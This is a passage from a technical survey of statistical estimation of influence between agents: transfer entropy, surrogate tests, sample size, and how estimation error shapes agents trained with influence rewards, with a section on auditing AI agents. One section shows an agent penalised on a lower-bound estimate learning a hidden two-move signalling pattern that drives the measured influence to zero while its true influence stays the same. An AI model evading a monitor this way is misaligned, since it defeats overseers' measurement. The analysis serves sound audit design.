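| Shift A's series | Yes | Yes, except at the join | No |
| Swap whole episodes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shifting assumes that the agents behave the same way throughout the record. The shift also has to be long enough to break the link. If A's behaviour changes slowly, shifting its record by two or three steps leaves most of the link in place.

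Swapping episodes helps when something happens at the same time in every episode. Suppose a bell always rings at step 50, and A heads home at once while B, which is slower to respond to the bell, heads home a step later. Shifting A's series destroys this shared timing, so the bell's effect looks like influence from A. Swapping episodes keeps the timing, so the surrogates contain the same false influence and the test doesn't count it as evidence.

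However, swapping is valid only if the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that, without influence, any of A's episodes could equally well have occurred alongside any of B's. Agents that learn between episodes violate this condition. In the earlier example, A and B ignore each other, but both go left 90% of the time early in training and 10% of the time later. Transfer entropy with one step of memory is then 0.063 nats over the pooled data. Swapping pairs early episodes with late ones, which removes this shared pattern from the surrogates, so the test falsely detects influence if the record is long enough.

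The analyst can avoid this by swapping only between episodes from the same stage of training, or from the same map if the maps differ. But small groups limit how low the p-value can go. Five episodes can be paired in only 120 ways, so it can't fall below 1/120, or about 0.008.

### Why streaks produce false positives

Behaviour is autocorrelated when what an agent does now is related to what it did earlier. Suppose A and B ignore each other, but each repeats its last move with probability 0.9, so both move in streaks. If a long streak of A's happens to overlap one of B's, their actions match many times in a row, and this one coincidence looks like many separate matches. Shuffling single steps breaks up A's streaks, so the surrogates rarely contain such long runs of matches, and the influence estimated from them is too low.

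We can express the problem as an effective sample size, the number of independent steps that would give the same amount of noise. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) traces the idea to work by Bartlett in 1935. For the correlation between two unrelated series, it is approximately

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+2\sum_{u\ge 1}\rho_A(u)\,\rho_B(u)},$$

where $\rho_A(u)$ is the correlation between A's actions $u$ steps apart, and $\rho_B(u)$ is the same for B. In the example both are $0.8^u$, so the denominator is 4.56 and 1,000 steps are worth about 220 independent ones. A test of the mutual information between the agents' actions that ignores this gives false positives about 36% of the time instead of 5%. A longer record doesn't help, because the effective size stays the same fraction of $N$.

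Transfer entropy solves the problem here because B's next move depends only on its last move, and the analyst conditions on that move. If each agent instead repeats its move from two steps earlier with probability 0.9, conditioning on only the last move removes none of the dependence, and about 45% of tests give false positives. Conditioning on the last two moves brings the rate back to about 5% in a long record.

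*Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017) warns that conditioning on B's past may not be enough, because a permutation test, which shuffles the data, can give false positives when A's series is autocorrelated. For discrete actions in a long record, this conflicts with Barnett and Bossomaier's result, which allows A to be autocorrelated as long as the history covers everything B responds to from its own past. Short records and other estimators have no such guarantee.

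Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020) measured false-positive rates in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*. They simulated 1,000 pairs of unrelated series, each 512 steps long, and filtered them to increase their autocorrelation. With the stronger filters, standard tests of mutual information at the 5% level falsely detected a link in over 15% of pairs. Lengthening the series while keeping the filter fixed did not lower the rate.

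In tests on brain-imaging recordings, the standard chi-squared test had a false-positive rate of over 80% for mutual information and over 65% for Granger causality, which is equivalent to transfer entropy when the data are jointly normal. Granger causality already accounts for each series' past, so conditioning on the past was not enough to control false positives in these recordings. Replacing the number of steps with the effective number brought the rates back to about 5%. That correction is for linear measures, so an analyst can't apply it directly to an estimate from KSG or a neural network.

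Autocorrelation can also hide influence. If A tends to repeat its moves and B tends to alternate, their autocorrelations have opposite signs at odd lags, and the effective sample size can be larger than $N$. In an experiment of this kind by Cliff and colleagues, where a weak link existed, the standard test detected it in 4.9% of trials, no better than the test's nominal false-positive rate. Their corrected test detected it in 15.7%.

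### Effective transfer entropy

Surrogates can also help to correct the size of an estimate. Tabachová, Jizba and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy*, describe effective transfer entropy, which subtracts the estimate from a shuffled copy of A:

$$\hat T^{\text{eff}}_{A\to B} = \hat T_{A\to B} - \hat T_{A_{\text{shuffled}}\to B}.$$

The true transfer entropy from a shuffled A is zero, so one can treat whatever the estimator returns for it as bias. A single shuffle adds its own noise, so it is better to subtract the average over many shuffles from the original estimate. For two independent coin-tossing agents, that average is about $1/N$, the same as the leading bias from the plug-in formula.

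The correction is only approximate, because shuffling can change the bias. Suppose B chooses uniformly among nine actions at every step and A always copies B's action in the same step. A's last action then adds no information beyond B's last action, so the plug-in transfer entropy is exactly zero in any record. Shuffling A breaks the match between their past actions and creates many new combinations. The surrogates average 0.345 nats at 1,000 steps, so the effective transfer entropy is −0.345 nats. The surrogate test is too strict here for the same reason.

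Subtracting a shuffled estimate can also remove too little error. A random shuffle destroys autocorrelation, so if overlapping streaks are raising the real estimate, the subtraction leaves that error in place. Destroying autocorrelation also flattens the power spectrum, which describes how strongly a series varies at each frequency, although Tabachová and colleagues include the spectrum among the properties that shuffling preserves.

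A positive effective transfer entropy isn't evidence of influence. In long records, the plug-in estimates for two independent coin-tossing agents follow an exponential distribution. An exponential variable exceeds its mean about 37% of the time, so about 37% of such pairs will have a positive value even after the mean is subtracted. Zero is a more meaningful threshold for Kirkley's measure, which includes the extra information needed to describe B's behaviour in more detail.

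### How long a record has to be

For discrete actions, a formula can often replace the surrogates. As Barnett and Bossomaier showed, $2N$ times the plug-in estimate follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom when there is no influence. For this to hold, nothing beyond the recorded pasts can connect B's successive actions. With two actions per agent and one step of memory, $d$ is 2 and the p-value is simply

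$$p = e^{-N\hat T}.$$

An estimate of 0.04 nats from 100 steps gives a p-value of $e^{-4}$, or 0.018, the same as in the surrogate example. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate has to exceed $3.0/N$, which is 0.030 nats at 100 steps.

To find out how long the record should be, the analyst also needs the distribution of the estimate when the influence is real. This is a noncentral chi-squared distribution, in which the true influence shifts the values upwards by an average of $\lambda = 2NT$. Power is the chance that the test detects the influence. With two degrees of freedom, 80% power at the 5% level requires $\lambda$ to be 9.63, so for a true influence of 0.01 nats

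$$N = \frac{\lambda}{2T} = \frac{9.63}{2\times 0.01} \approx 480.$$

With only 100 steps, the power is 23%. The threshold is then 0.030, so any estimate that passes the test is at least three times the true value. Significant results from short records therefore overstate weak influence, even if the influence is real.

The number of steps needed to detect influence is inversely proportional to the influence, which shrinks with the square of the copying rate's distance from 50%. Detecting an agent that copies 52% of the time takes about 6,000 steps. Larger action sets and longer memories also increase the number of steps needed, because they add degrees of freedom and therefore noise. The next table keeps the true influence at 0.01 nats.

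| Actions per agent | Steps of memory | Degrees of freedom | Independent steps for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 480 |
| 4 | 1 | 36 | 1,320 |
| 2 | 3 | 56 | 1,580 |
| 9 | 1 | 576 | 4,500 |

If the agents' streaks remain after conditioning and each independent step takes 4.56 recorded ones, 480 independent steps require about 2,200 recorded steps. The analyst also has to correct the threshold to avoid the extra false positives.

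The last row of the table is optimistic. With nine actions per agent, 4,500 steps give only about six examples of each combination, and the average estimate without influence is about 4% higher than the formula predicts, which is enough to push the false-positive rate well above 5%. Lizier adds that estimates approach the chi-squared distribution much more slowly when some actions are rare. If A and B each go right 2% of the time, independently, B is unlikely to go right just after A does even once in 500 steps. Surrogates are safer in both situations because they have the same sparse counts as the original data.

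Neither surrogates nor the chi-squared formula for zero influence gives an error bar for real influence. Kontoyiannis and Skoularidou (2015), in *Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality*, proved that the plug-in estimator's error shrinks as $1/N$ when there is no influence, but typically only as $1/\sqrt N$ when there is. Their measure, directed information, is closely related to transfer entropy but also counts A's action in the same step. If B copies A with probability 0.8, estimates from 100 steps have a standard deviation of about 0.056 nats, compared with about 0.01 for surrogates of the same record.

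The p-value also makes it easier to compare directions of influence when the agents have different numbers of actions, because the degrees of freedom account for the difference in bias. *Statistical inference of lead-lag at various timescales between asynchronous time series* (2022) uses p-values of transfer entropy, not raw estimates, to infer which of two series leads the other.

### Many pairs and many delays

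A group of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)$ directed pairs, so five agents have 20. If none of them influences another, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of giving at least one false positive.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive, at or below 5%. For 20 pairs, each p-value has to be below 0.0025. With two actions and one step of memory, the estimate then has to exceed $6.0/N$ instead of $3.0/N$.

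The threshold rises only with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so the correction costs less data than one might expect:

| Agents | Directed pairs | Threshold for each estimate (nats) | Steps for 80% power at 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair chosen in advance | 1 | 3.0/N | 480 |
| 5 | 20 | 6.0/N | 870 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 12.2/N | 1,620 |

Testing many pairs with surrogates can take a lot of computation. With 9,900 pairs, each p-value has to be below about 0.000005, which requires at least 198,000 surrogates per pair. Cekic, Grandjean and Renaud (2017), in *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience*, mention a brain study that used 190,000 permutations to test transfer entropy.

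An analyst mapping a large network may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false links among those she reports. The usual procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$, and accepts that link and all links with smaller p-values.

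Suppose the smallest p-values among 20 pairs are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.2. The Bonferroni correction accepts only the first. The procedure that controls the false discovery rate compares the four with thresholds of 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so it accepts them all. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the links it accepts will be false. But this doesn't mean that any particular link has a 5% chance of being false.

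Searching over delays requires a correction too. *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish* (2017) estimated transfer entropy between fish at 50 candidate delays and selected 0.12 seconds. It used a chi-squared test with a Bonferroni correction for the 50 delays, and the transfer entropy was significant at every delay. The test therefore supported a link between the fish, but it couldn't show which delay was right.

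The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary for neighbouring delays, because their estimates tend to rise and fall together. The analyst can instead repeat the whole search on every surrogate, keep the largest estimate from each, and compare the largest estimate from the real data with those. This accounts for the overlap between delays, and it also works for a search over memory lengths, provided the surrogates preserve the agents' streaks.

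## What does estimation error do to agents rewarded for influence?

An agent rewarded for influence learns to raise the estimate of its influence. If the estimate is too high in some situations, the agent will seek out those situations, even if it has no influence there. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest available test of how much this matters. Adding heavy noise to a learned model in a simulated StarCraft battle lowered the agents' win rate from 95.6% to 82.4%, which is below the 90.5% win rate of agents with no influence reward.

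### Which errors change what an agent learns

We can split the estimated influence of A's action $a$ in situation $s$ into the true influence $c$ and three errors:

$$\hat c(s,a) = c(s,a) + k + \delta(s,a) + \eta.$$

Here $k$ is the same everywhere, $\delta$ depends on the situation and the action, and $\eta$ is random noise with an average of zero. If the game pays $r$ at each step and the influence reward has weight $\beta$, A's average total over an episode of $T$ steps is

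$$\mathrm{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t+\beta c_t\big) + \beta k T + \beta\,\mathrm{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta(s_t,a_t).$$

The noise averages out, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best, but A needs more experience to find it. Suppose A knows B's true probabilities but uses the noisier score based on B's single actual response. A needs about 33 rounds for its average score to be two standard errors above zero if B copies A 80% of the time, and about 800 if B copies A 57% of the time.

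Some learning methods turn noise into bias. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table of estimates of the future reward of each action in each situation. It updates the table using the highest estimate available at the next step, which is too high on average when the estimates are noisy.

If every episode has the same length, the constant error adds $\beta k T$ to A's total whatever A does, so it doesn't affect A's preferences. But if A can end the episode, the error gives it a reason to stall or to hurry. For example, if finishing a task ends the episode and the error adds 0.02 points per step, A can earn an extra 1.8 points by finishing 90 steps later.

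The remaining error, $\delta$, changes what A seeks. More experience doesn't help A ignore it, because A's rewards really are higher where $\delta$ is higher.

### An orchard and a riverbank

Suppose A can spend its time in an orchard or on a riverbank, and the game gives it the same reward in both. In the orchard, B copies A 57% of the time, and A's model predicts this correctly. On the riverbank, B ignores A, but the model predicts that B copies A 60% of the time.

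| Place | True influence (nats) | Model-implied influence (nats) | Held-out influence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Riverbank | 0 | 0.020 | −0.020 |

An agent rewarded for model-implied influence prefers the riverbank, where it has no influence. With an influence weight of 2.5, about what Jaques and colleagues used with a learned model in Harvest, the orchard would have to yield 0.026 more points per step to change that preference.

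Influence rewards can strongly affect behaviour. In a small test game by Jaques and colleagues, one agent could either open a box in which another agent was trapped or collect apples. Agents without the influence reward never opened the box, while agents with it opened it in 88% of runs. Opening the box happened to help the trapped agent, but a wrong estimate of influence could steer an agent just as strongly.

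### Why training finds overestimates

An agent that compares many situations is likely to settle on one where it overestimates its influence. Suppose there are 100 places, B ignores A in all of them, and A's model has learned from 100 rounds in each. If the model works like the plug-in estimator with two actions per agent and one step of memory, the estimated influence averages 0.010 nats per place, even though the true influence is zero. The highest of the 100 estimates averages 0.052 nats, which equals the true influence on an agent that copies 66% of the time. During training, A repeats this kind of search each time it updates its policy.

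The error also tends to shrink in the places where the model gets more data. If the model estimates B's copying rate from $n$ rounds in a place where B ignores A, the false influence averages about $0.5/n$ nats. On the riverbank, 25 rounds would typically leave an error of 0.1 in the copying rate, enough to produce the 0.020 nats in the table. After 50 rounds the average falls to 0.010, and A no longer has much reason to prefer the riverbank. It may then move to another place where its model estimates the copying rate poorly. In this case the error works like a bonus for exploring and may do little harm.

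Underestimates can last longer than overestimates. If the model had missed B's copying in the orchard, A would have earned nothing for going there, so it would have collected little of the data that could correct the model.

Overestimates can also become permanent if B keeps changing, because the model then has to give more weight to recent rounds. If it effectively uses only the last 50, its estimates will continue to include about 0.010 nats of false influence on average, however long A stays.

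Jaques and colleagues raised the weight of the influence reward gradually, over 20 to 350 million steps. This gives the model time to improve before its errors have much effect on the agents' total reward, though they don't present it as protection against model error.

### Penalties on influence

A designer who wants an agent to leave others alone might subtract the agent's estimated influence on them from its reward. Training then steers the agent toward situations where the estimate is too low, because it can influence others there without the full penalty. Training also makes the agent unnecessarily avoid situations where the estimate is too high.

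Suppose A can steer B in two ways. B may respond to A's latest move, or to whether A's last two moves were the same. In either case B does what A wants with probability 0.8, so the true influence is 0.193 nats. An estimator that uses only A's latest move detects the first kind of influence but gives zero for the second, as long as A's moves are otherwise random. If A is penalized based on this estimate, it learns to steer B with the two-move pattern, which lowers the estimate to zero but leaves the true influence at 0.193 nats.

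The same can happen with any estimator that is only a lower bound, since the true influence can be high even when the estimate is low. A ceiling on the estimate also limits the penalty. If the estimator samples four of A's messages, including the real one, the penalty stops growing at 1.386 nats, however much more influence A has.

A designer who penalises influence needs an upper bound on it. If A gets a valid upper bound down to 0.05 nats, its true influence is at most 0.05 nats. But the bound has to stay valid as A changes its behaviour, and vCLUB, for example, is an upper bound only while its model of B is accurate enough. If the designer rewards influence instead, a lower bound is safer because A can't earn a high average score without real influence.

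### Transfer entropy in a robot's reward

Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested both rewarding and penalising the transfer entropy from the partner's past to the robot's next action. This rewards or penalises the robot for responding to its partner, not for influencing it.

In the game, two players approach each other along a corridor. Each has a private goal, either to meet the other or to pass. The players make five moves, choosing left, right or straight ahead each time, and earn 10 points for success or lose 10 for failure.

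The robot learns by Q-learning, and the estimate comes from its own Q-table:

$$\hat T = H\big(\mathrm{softmax}\,\bar Q(\cdot\mid s)\big) - H\big(\mathrm{softmax}\,Q(\cdot\mid s,o)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the robot's recent positions, $o$ is the partner's, and $\bar Q$ is the average of $Q$ over the partner's possible histories. The softmax turns values into probabilities, and larger gaps between the values put more probability on the highest one. The robot doesn't need a model of its partner.

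Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of agents together in simulation for 30,000 episodes and repeated this six times. The table shows how often the pairs succeeded when they had the same goal and the average transfer entropy estimated for each agent. Agents that move at random succeed 50% of the time.

| Pair of agents | Success with a shared goal | Estimated transfer entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
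| Both rewarded | 91.7% | 1.44 and 1.43 |
| One rewarded, one neutral | 77.0% | 1.30 and 0.75 |
| One rewarded, one penalised | 65.5% | 1.25 and 0.80 |
| Both neutral | 63.5% | 0.56 and 0.55 |
| One neutral, one penalised | 51.4% | 0.44 and 0.64 |
| Both penalised | 49.7% | 0.47 and 0.46 |

The reward clearly changed how well the pairs cooperated, but the penalty didn't lower transfer entropy, the quantity it penalised. With each kind of partner, penalised agents averaged slightly higher transfer entropy than neutral ones. With a neutral partner, for example, the average was 0.64 bits for a penalised agent and about 0.56 for a neutral one.

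A likely reason is that the estimate depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose the robot's three actions have values of 1, 0 and 0 when it takes the partner into account, and equal values when it doesn't. The estimate is 0.18 bits. Doubling all the rewards changes the values to 2, 0 and 0 and raises the estimate to 0.62 bits, although the robot ranks its actions as before. Any large extra reward, positive or negative, can widen the gaps in the table and so raise the estimate.

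Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues fits this explanation. They rewarded some agents for having low entropy when they took the partner into account, and penalised others for it. The entropy was about 0.5 bits when both agents in a pair were rewarded, about 0.6 when both were penalised, and about 1.0 for neutral agents.

That experiment also leaves open whether constant errors affect learning. In the trained agents, the entropy without the partner was always at its maximum of 1.585 bits. If this had been true throughout training, rewarding transfer entropy would have differed from rewarding low entropy only by a constant and a scale. Every game lasts five moves, so the constant shouldn't matter. Yet with a shared goal, pairs rewarded for low entropy succeeded 67.1% of the time, compared with 91.7% for pairs rewarded for transfer entropy. The entropy without the partner may have varied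 during training, or the scaling may have differed. The constant could also have mattered during learning, because if untried actions start with a value of zero, adding a constant to every reward changes how they compare with actions already tried.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the trained agents with people. On screen, 26 participants played 100 rounds against each kind of agent. They did best with the rewarded agent, whether the goals matched or conflicted. In a real corridor, 10 participants walked towards a Fetch robot 80 times under the rewarded policy and 80 times under the penalised one. They succeeded much more often with the rewarded robot when the goals matched, but did somewhat better against the penalised robot when the goals conflicted. The corridor test had no neutral robot, so its results can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the penalty.

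### Limiting the damage

Giving the influence reward only for visible agents, as Jaques and colleagues did with their learned models, removes some of the worst estimates but makes the total error depend on how many agents A can see. Suppose the model overestimates A's influence by 0.020 nats for each visible agent. With a weight of 2.5 on the influence reward, as in Harvest, and 1 on the game's reward, A gains 0.20 points per step from this error by standing near four others, as much as from collecting an apple every five steps.

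Agents rewarded for influence could also stay close together when the estimate is perfect. Jaques and colleagues cite work on game characters that maximised the mutual information between their actions and the player's future state. These characters computed the mutual information directly rather than with a learned model, and they still tended to stay near the player. An agent may therefore stay close to others because of real influence, model error or both. In their experiments with real policies, Jaques and colleagues also rewarded influence on agents out of view. But they report no learned-model version without the restriction to agents in view, so their results don't show how much it helped.

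Held-out scoring would fix the orchard example, because the riverbank would score −0.020 nats and the orchard 0.010. But the scores are noisy, so A would need hundreds of rounds to detect influence as weak as the orchard's. The best Harvest setting with real policies used a score of this form, but its probabilities came from B's own network, so it didn't test whether held-out scoring protects against model error.

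Another option is to train several models separately, as an ensemble, and average their predictions before computing influence. If B ignores A and five models have independent errors of about 0.1 in B's copying rate, the influence computed from each model averages 0.020 nats. Averaging the five influence scores still gives 0.020, but averaging the predictions first reduces the estimate to 0.004.

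The agent can also reduce its reward when its models disagree. For example, it could take the reward only if all five models predict that B responds in the same direction. If B ignores A and the models' errors are independent, they all agree by chance only one time in 16. But if B copies A 57% of the time, they all agree only about a quarter of the time, so A usually gets no reward for real influence until its models improve. If the agent is penalized for influence instead, it should increase the penalty when it is uncertain.

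An ensemble can't detect errors that all its models share. If the models all train on the same outdated record of B's behaviour, they can all make the same wrong prediction. Yu and colleagues suggest ensembles as future work, but their experiments use a single model.

### Gating by task advantage

MAGIC, the method of Yu and colleagues, reduces the influence reward when the team is doing badly. It works as follows:

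1. Train a model to predict the next state of the game from the current state and everyone's actions.
2. Start from a real moment and use the model to simulate three steps ahead with A's actual action.
3. Repeat the simulation with 64 alternative actions for A, keeping the other agents' first actions the same.
4. Measure how far apart A's teammates end up in the different simulations, in position, health and so on. Average these distances to get A's influence score.
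5. Multiply the score by a gate between 0 and 1, which is higher when the latest step went better for the team than expected.

The score is a distance between states, so it isn't in nats. Like model-implied influence, it can't be negative, so it has the same upward bias. Yu and colleagues prove that the error in the score is at most a constant times the average prediction error in the simulations, so the bound doesn't help when the predictions are poor.

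The gate is a smooth function of the team's advantage, which is how much better the step turned out than a learned value function predicted. It equals 0.5 for an average step, 0.27 for a step one standard deviation below average, and 0.73 for a step one standard deviation above. The gate doesn't correct the influence estimate, so a false score still earns a reward on a bad step, though a smaller one.

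Yu and colleagues tested the effect of model error on a StarCraft map where five soldiers fight six. They either trained the model less or added noise to it. They then measured how well the model's scores distinguished actions with large real effects from actions with small ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Influence reward | How well scores identify large effects | Win rate |
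|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.5% |
| Fully trained model | 0.91 | 95.6% |
| Half the training | 0.74 | 91.2% |
| A quarter of the training | 0.57 | 86.8% |
| Moderate noise in the model | 0.79 | 91.5% |
| Heavy noise in the model | 0.55 | 82.4% |

Even with the gate, using a bad enough model was worse than giving no influence reward. Simulating further ahead had the same effect. At ten steps, the scores were no better than guessing and the win rate fell to 75.3%.

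On a harder map, however, the win rate was 62.5% with a ten-step simulation that was also no better than guessing, compared with 54.8% with no influence reward. The gate may explain this, because multiplying even an uninformative score by the gate still rewards agents more for steps that help the team. Yu and colleagues didn't test the gate with a constant in place of the influence score, so it's unclear how much of MAGIC's benefit comes from measuring influence.

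In a game where agents chase prey, adding the gate to the influence score raised the final return from 47.3 to 57.6 under normal conditions. Heavy random noise in the agents' movements made the influence scores almost useless. With this noise, the return was 14.2 without the gate, 22.8 with it and 21.4 with no influence reward. So the gate seems to have prevented most of the harm, although the results varied a lot between the five runs of each method.

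PMIC, a method by Li and colleagues, makes a coarser adjustment by raising mutual information in episodes with high returns and lowering it in episodes with low returns. Yu and colleagues, who developed MAGIC, tested both methods on six StarCraft maps. PMIC's average win rate was 69.4%, compared with 73.3% for the same kind of agent without an influence reward and 86.0% for MAGIC.

### Reproductions and the missing comparison

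A limited search found no independent reproduction of the original results in Cleanup and Harvest, though one may exist. *An Open Source Implementation of Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues, 2019) provides code for both games, but three of the five people credited also worked on the original paper.

Yu and colleagues tested the original influence reward in three other games, with a different learning algorithm and five runs each. The reward raised the final return from 34.1 to 42.9 in a prey-chasing game. It also helped in a game that mixes cooperation and competition, but the gain in a navigation game was too small to distinguish from chance. Yu and colleagues don't specify whether they computed the reward from the agents' real policies or from a learned model.

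None of these experiments isolates the effect of estimation error. That would require training the same agents in the same game on their true influence and on a learned model's estimate of it, with the same formula, timing and weight. Jaques and colleagues changed several of these between their experiments. Yu and colleagues kept them fixed while making the model worse, which shows that extra error can do harm. But they didn't train any agents on the true effects, so we don't know how much harm the error left in their best model did. Yu and colleagues needed the true effects to check how well the model identified large effects, so they could probably have used the true effects as a reward.

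## What can an audit conclude from an estimated influence?

An audit can conclude that A influences B if the estimate is higher than chance would produce. It can conclude that A's influence is below a threshold if the upper confidence limit, the highest value that the data leave plausible, is below that threshold. A short record often supports neither conclusion. In 100 steps of the two-action example, an estimate of 0.015 nats is not significant, and the true influence could be as high as 0.050 nats.

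### Showing influence and ruling it out

An audit may wrongly conclude that A influences B if the estimate is too high. This can result from the bias of short records, overlapping streaks, memorised training data, or picking the largest of many estimates. If the estimate is too low, the audit may wrongly conclude that influence is below a limit. This can happen because the history is too short to cover what B responds to, the network trained badly, or B by chance copied A less often than usual.

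A non-significant test means that zero influence could explain the record, but larger values might explain it equally well. The result is therefore not evidence of low influence.

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.020 nats, which is A's influence when B copies it 60% of the time. An auditor has 100 steps and estimates 0.015 nats, using plug-in transfer entropy with one step of memory. The p-value is $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22. To find the upper limit, she looks for the true influence at which an estimate this low would occur only 5% of the time. As in the power calculations, $2N$ times the estimate follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so she solves

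$$P\big(\chi^2_2(\lambda) \le 2N\hat T\big) = 0.05, \qquad T_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\lambda}{2N}.$$

Here $2N\hat T$ is 3.0 and the solution is $\lambda \approx 10$, so the upper limit is 10/200, or 0.050 nats. A has that much influence on an agent that copies it about 66% of the time. The auditor can't conclude either that A influences B or that A is within the regulator's limit.

| Steps | Estimate (nats) | p-value | 95% upper limit (nats) | A influences B? | Below 0.020? |
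|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.22 | 0.050 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.094 | Shown | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.004 | Not shown | Shown |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.007 | Shown | Shown |

In the last row, A definitely influences B, but its influence is well within the limit. Long records often produce this result because they make even tiny influences statistically significant.

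If B ignores A completely, the auditor needs about 260 steps for an 80% chance of getting the upper limit below 0.020 nats. If the true influence is 0.010 nats, which is also below 0.020, she needs about 1,800 steps, because she has to distinguish 0.010 from 0.020.

The upper limit accounts only for chance error, so it can be very low even when B responds strongly to a pattern that the estimator misses because its history is too short. A limit on average influence can also miss control that A exerts only rarely. If B copies A perfectly in the 1% of situations that matter and ignores A in the rest, the average influence is 0.007 nats, well below the limit.

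### A bias that every pair shares

Some recent studies estimate the information between many pairs of AI agents and draw conclusions by comparing the estimates. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) trained twelve agents, each a small network, in three groups of four and rewarded each agent for choosing the same action as the rest of its group. They then estimated the mutual information between the agents' hidden units, treated each estimate as the strength of a link between two agents, and used a spectral method to split the agents where the links were weakest.

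For each pair of agents, Berg and colleagues recorded 150 episodes, sorted each unit's activity into eight bins of equal width, and averaged the estimates from 64 pairs of units. If two units are independent and use all eight bins, the leading term of the bias in each estimate is 7 × 7 / (2 × 150), or 0.163 nats. Averaging over 64 pairs reduces the noise but not the bias. Berg and colleagues describe no bias correction or shuffled baseline.

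This bias does little harm to the main result, which is about how the agents are grouped. In four of five training runs, the split separated one group cleanly from the other two, and repeating the procedure recovered all six pairs within the groups every time. If the bias adds the same amount to every link, and the agents' links have similar totals, the weakest point does not move.

The bias makes groups look less distinct. If the true information were 0.10 nats within groups and 0.02 between them, the ratio would be 5, but adding the bias of 0.163 nats to both reduces it to 1.4. The bias could also differ between pairs, because two units that each use only four of the eight bins would have a bias of 0.030 nats.

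A control experiment by Berg and colleagues provides some reassurance. They trained agents separately to imitate a fixed rule for their group, and the agents agreed with their group 98.4% of the time when given the same input. During the measurement, each agent received its own random inputs and nothing connected the agents, so the true information was zero and any positive estimate was error. The ratio of within-group to between-group estimates was 1.01, so the error was about the same within groups as between them. The average estimate in this control would have made a good baseline to subtract.

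In the same control, clear groups appeared when the separately trained agents all received the same inputs, although the agents had never interacted. This is a more serious problem because the members of each group in the main experiment also share an input, a target for the group, so the recovered groups may reflect only who received the same target. As the paper describes the setup, no agent receives another agent's action as input, so A's action has no influence on B's within an episode. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information can't distinguish interaction from common input, and suggest using the method to flag groups for closer inspection.

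Bias matters more for totals because the bias in each estimate adds up. Another experiment used a language model's internal states at four people's names in 200 prompts and summed the estimates for all six pairs of names. The total was 2.58 when the prompts described two teams and 1.13 when they described one. If those totals are in nats, the leading bias is about 0.12 per pair, or 0.74 overall. It could therefore account for nearly two-thirds of the lower total, and subtracting it from both totals would raise their ratio from 2.3 to 4.7.

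### What eight runs can identify

Language-model agents often make many decisions in one task, and an auditor may want to know which of them affected the result. *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) estimates this to decide where an expert's advice would help most. The method runs an agent eight times on the same task, finds situations that several runs reached, and computes the plug-in mutual information between the action taken in each situation and how the run ended. An action counts only if at least two runs took it.

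The score is zero if every run ended the same way, and at least 0.811 bits (0.56 nats) if no two actions ever led to the same ending. Any threshold between those values therefore separates the two cases without error. The proof of this needs no assumption about how the runs were sampled.

But the two cases describe only the eight runs, and the decision's actual effect may differ. Suppose a decision has no effect, and the agent chooses between two equally likely actions. With two equally likely endings, the runs will divide perfectly by action 0.8% of the time. With four equally likely endings, this happens 3.7% of the time, so an auditor who checks 100 such decisions should expect about four to look fully consequential.

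Liu and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They calculate that a decision with no effect scores 0.124 bits on average with two endings and 0.346 with four, and they use the score only to rank decisions. Ranking works well when the effect is strong. If the ending always follows the action, the decision outranks one with no effect 99.5% of the time. If the ending does not follow the action in a quarter of runs, that falls to 69%, and at three-eighths it is 52%, barely better than chance.

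The method can also miss decisions entirely. An action the agent takes 10% of the time has only a 19% chance of appearing at least twice in eight runs, so the analysis will usually omit a rare but disastrous action.

Interpreting the score as an effect of the decision requires assuming that the grouped situations are the same and that the description of the ending doesn't contain the action itself. The second assumption is doubtful in some of Liu and colleagues' experiments. For database tasks, the ending is the agent's final query, and for a crafting game it is the list of items the agent fetched or made. If the decision was which item to make, different actions produce different endings by definition. Liu and colleagues also warn that a hidden variable could produce a high score even if the action made no difference.

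The agents' later success doesn't show whether the scores were right. Expert advice improved accuracy in all 16 combinations of task and model, but under the final test procedure, one round of advice helped about as much when the decisions were chosen at random instead of by score.

### Synergy in groups of language models

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used more controls than either of these studies, and its results show how much the choice of control can matter. In each group, ten agents each guessed a number, trying to make the sum match a hidden target. They couldn't communicate, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. 200 groups received plain instructions, 200 also received a personality for each agent, and 200 received personalities and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

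The quantity is synergy, information that the agents provide only in combination, and not one agent's influence on another. One of his measures compares how well the group's error $V$ predicts itself with how well the individual guesses $X_k$ predict it:

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

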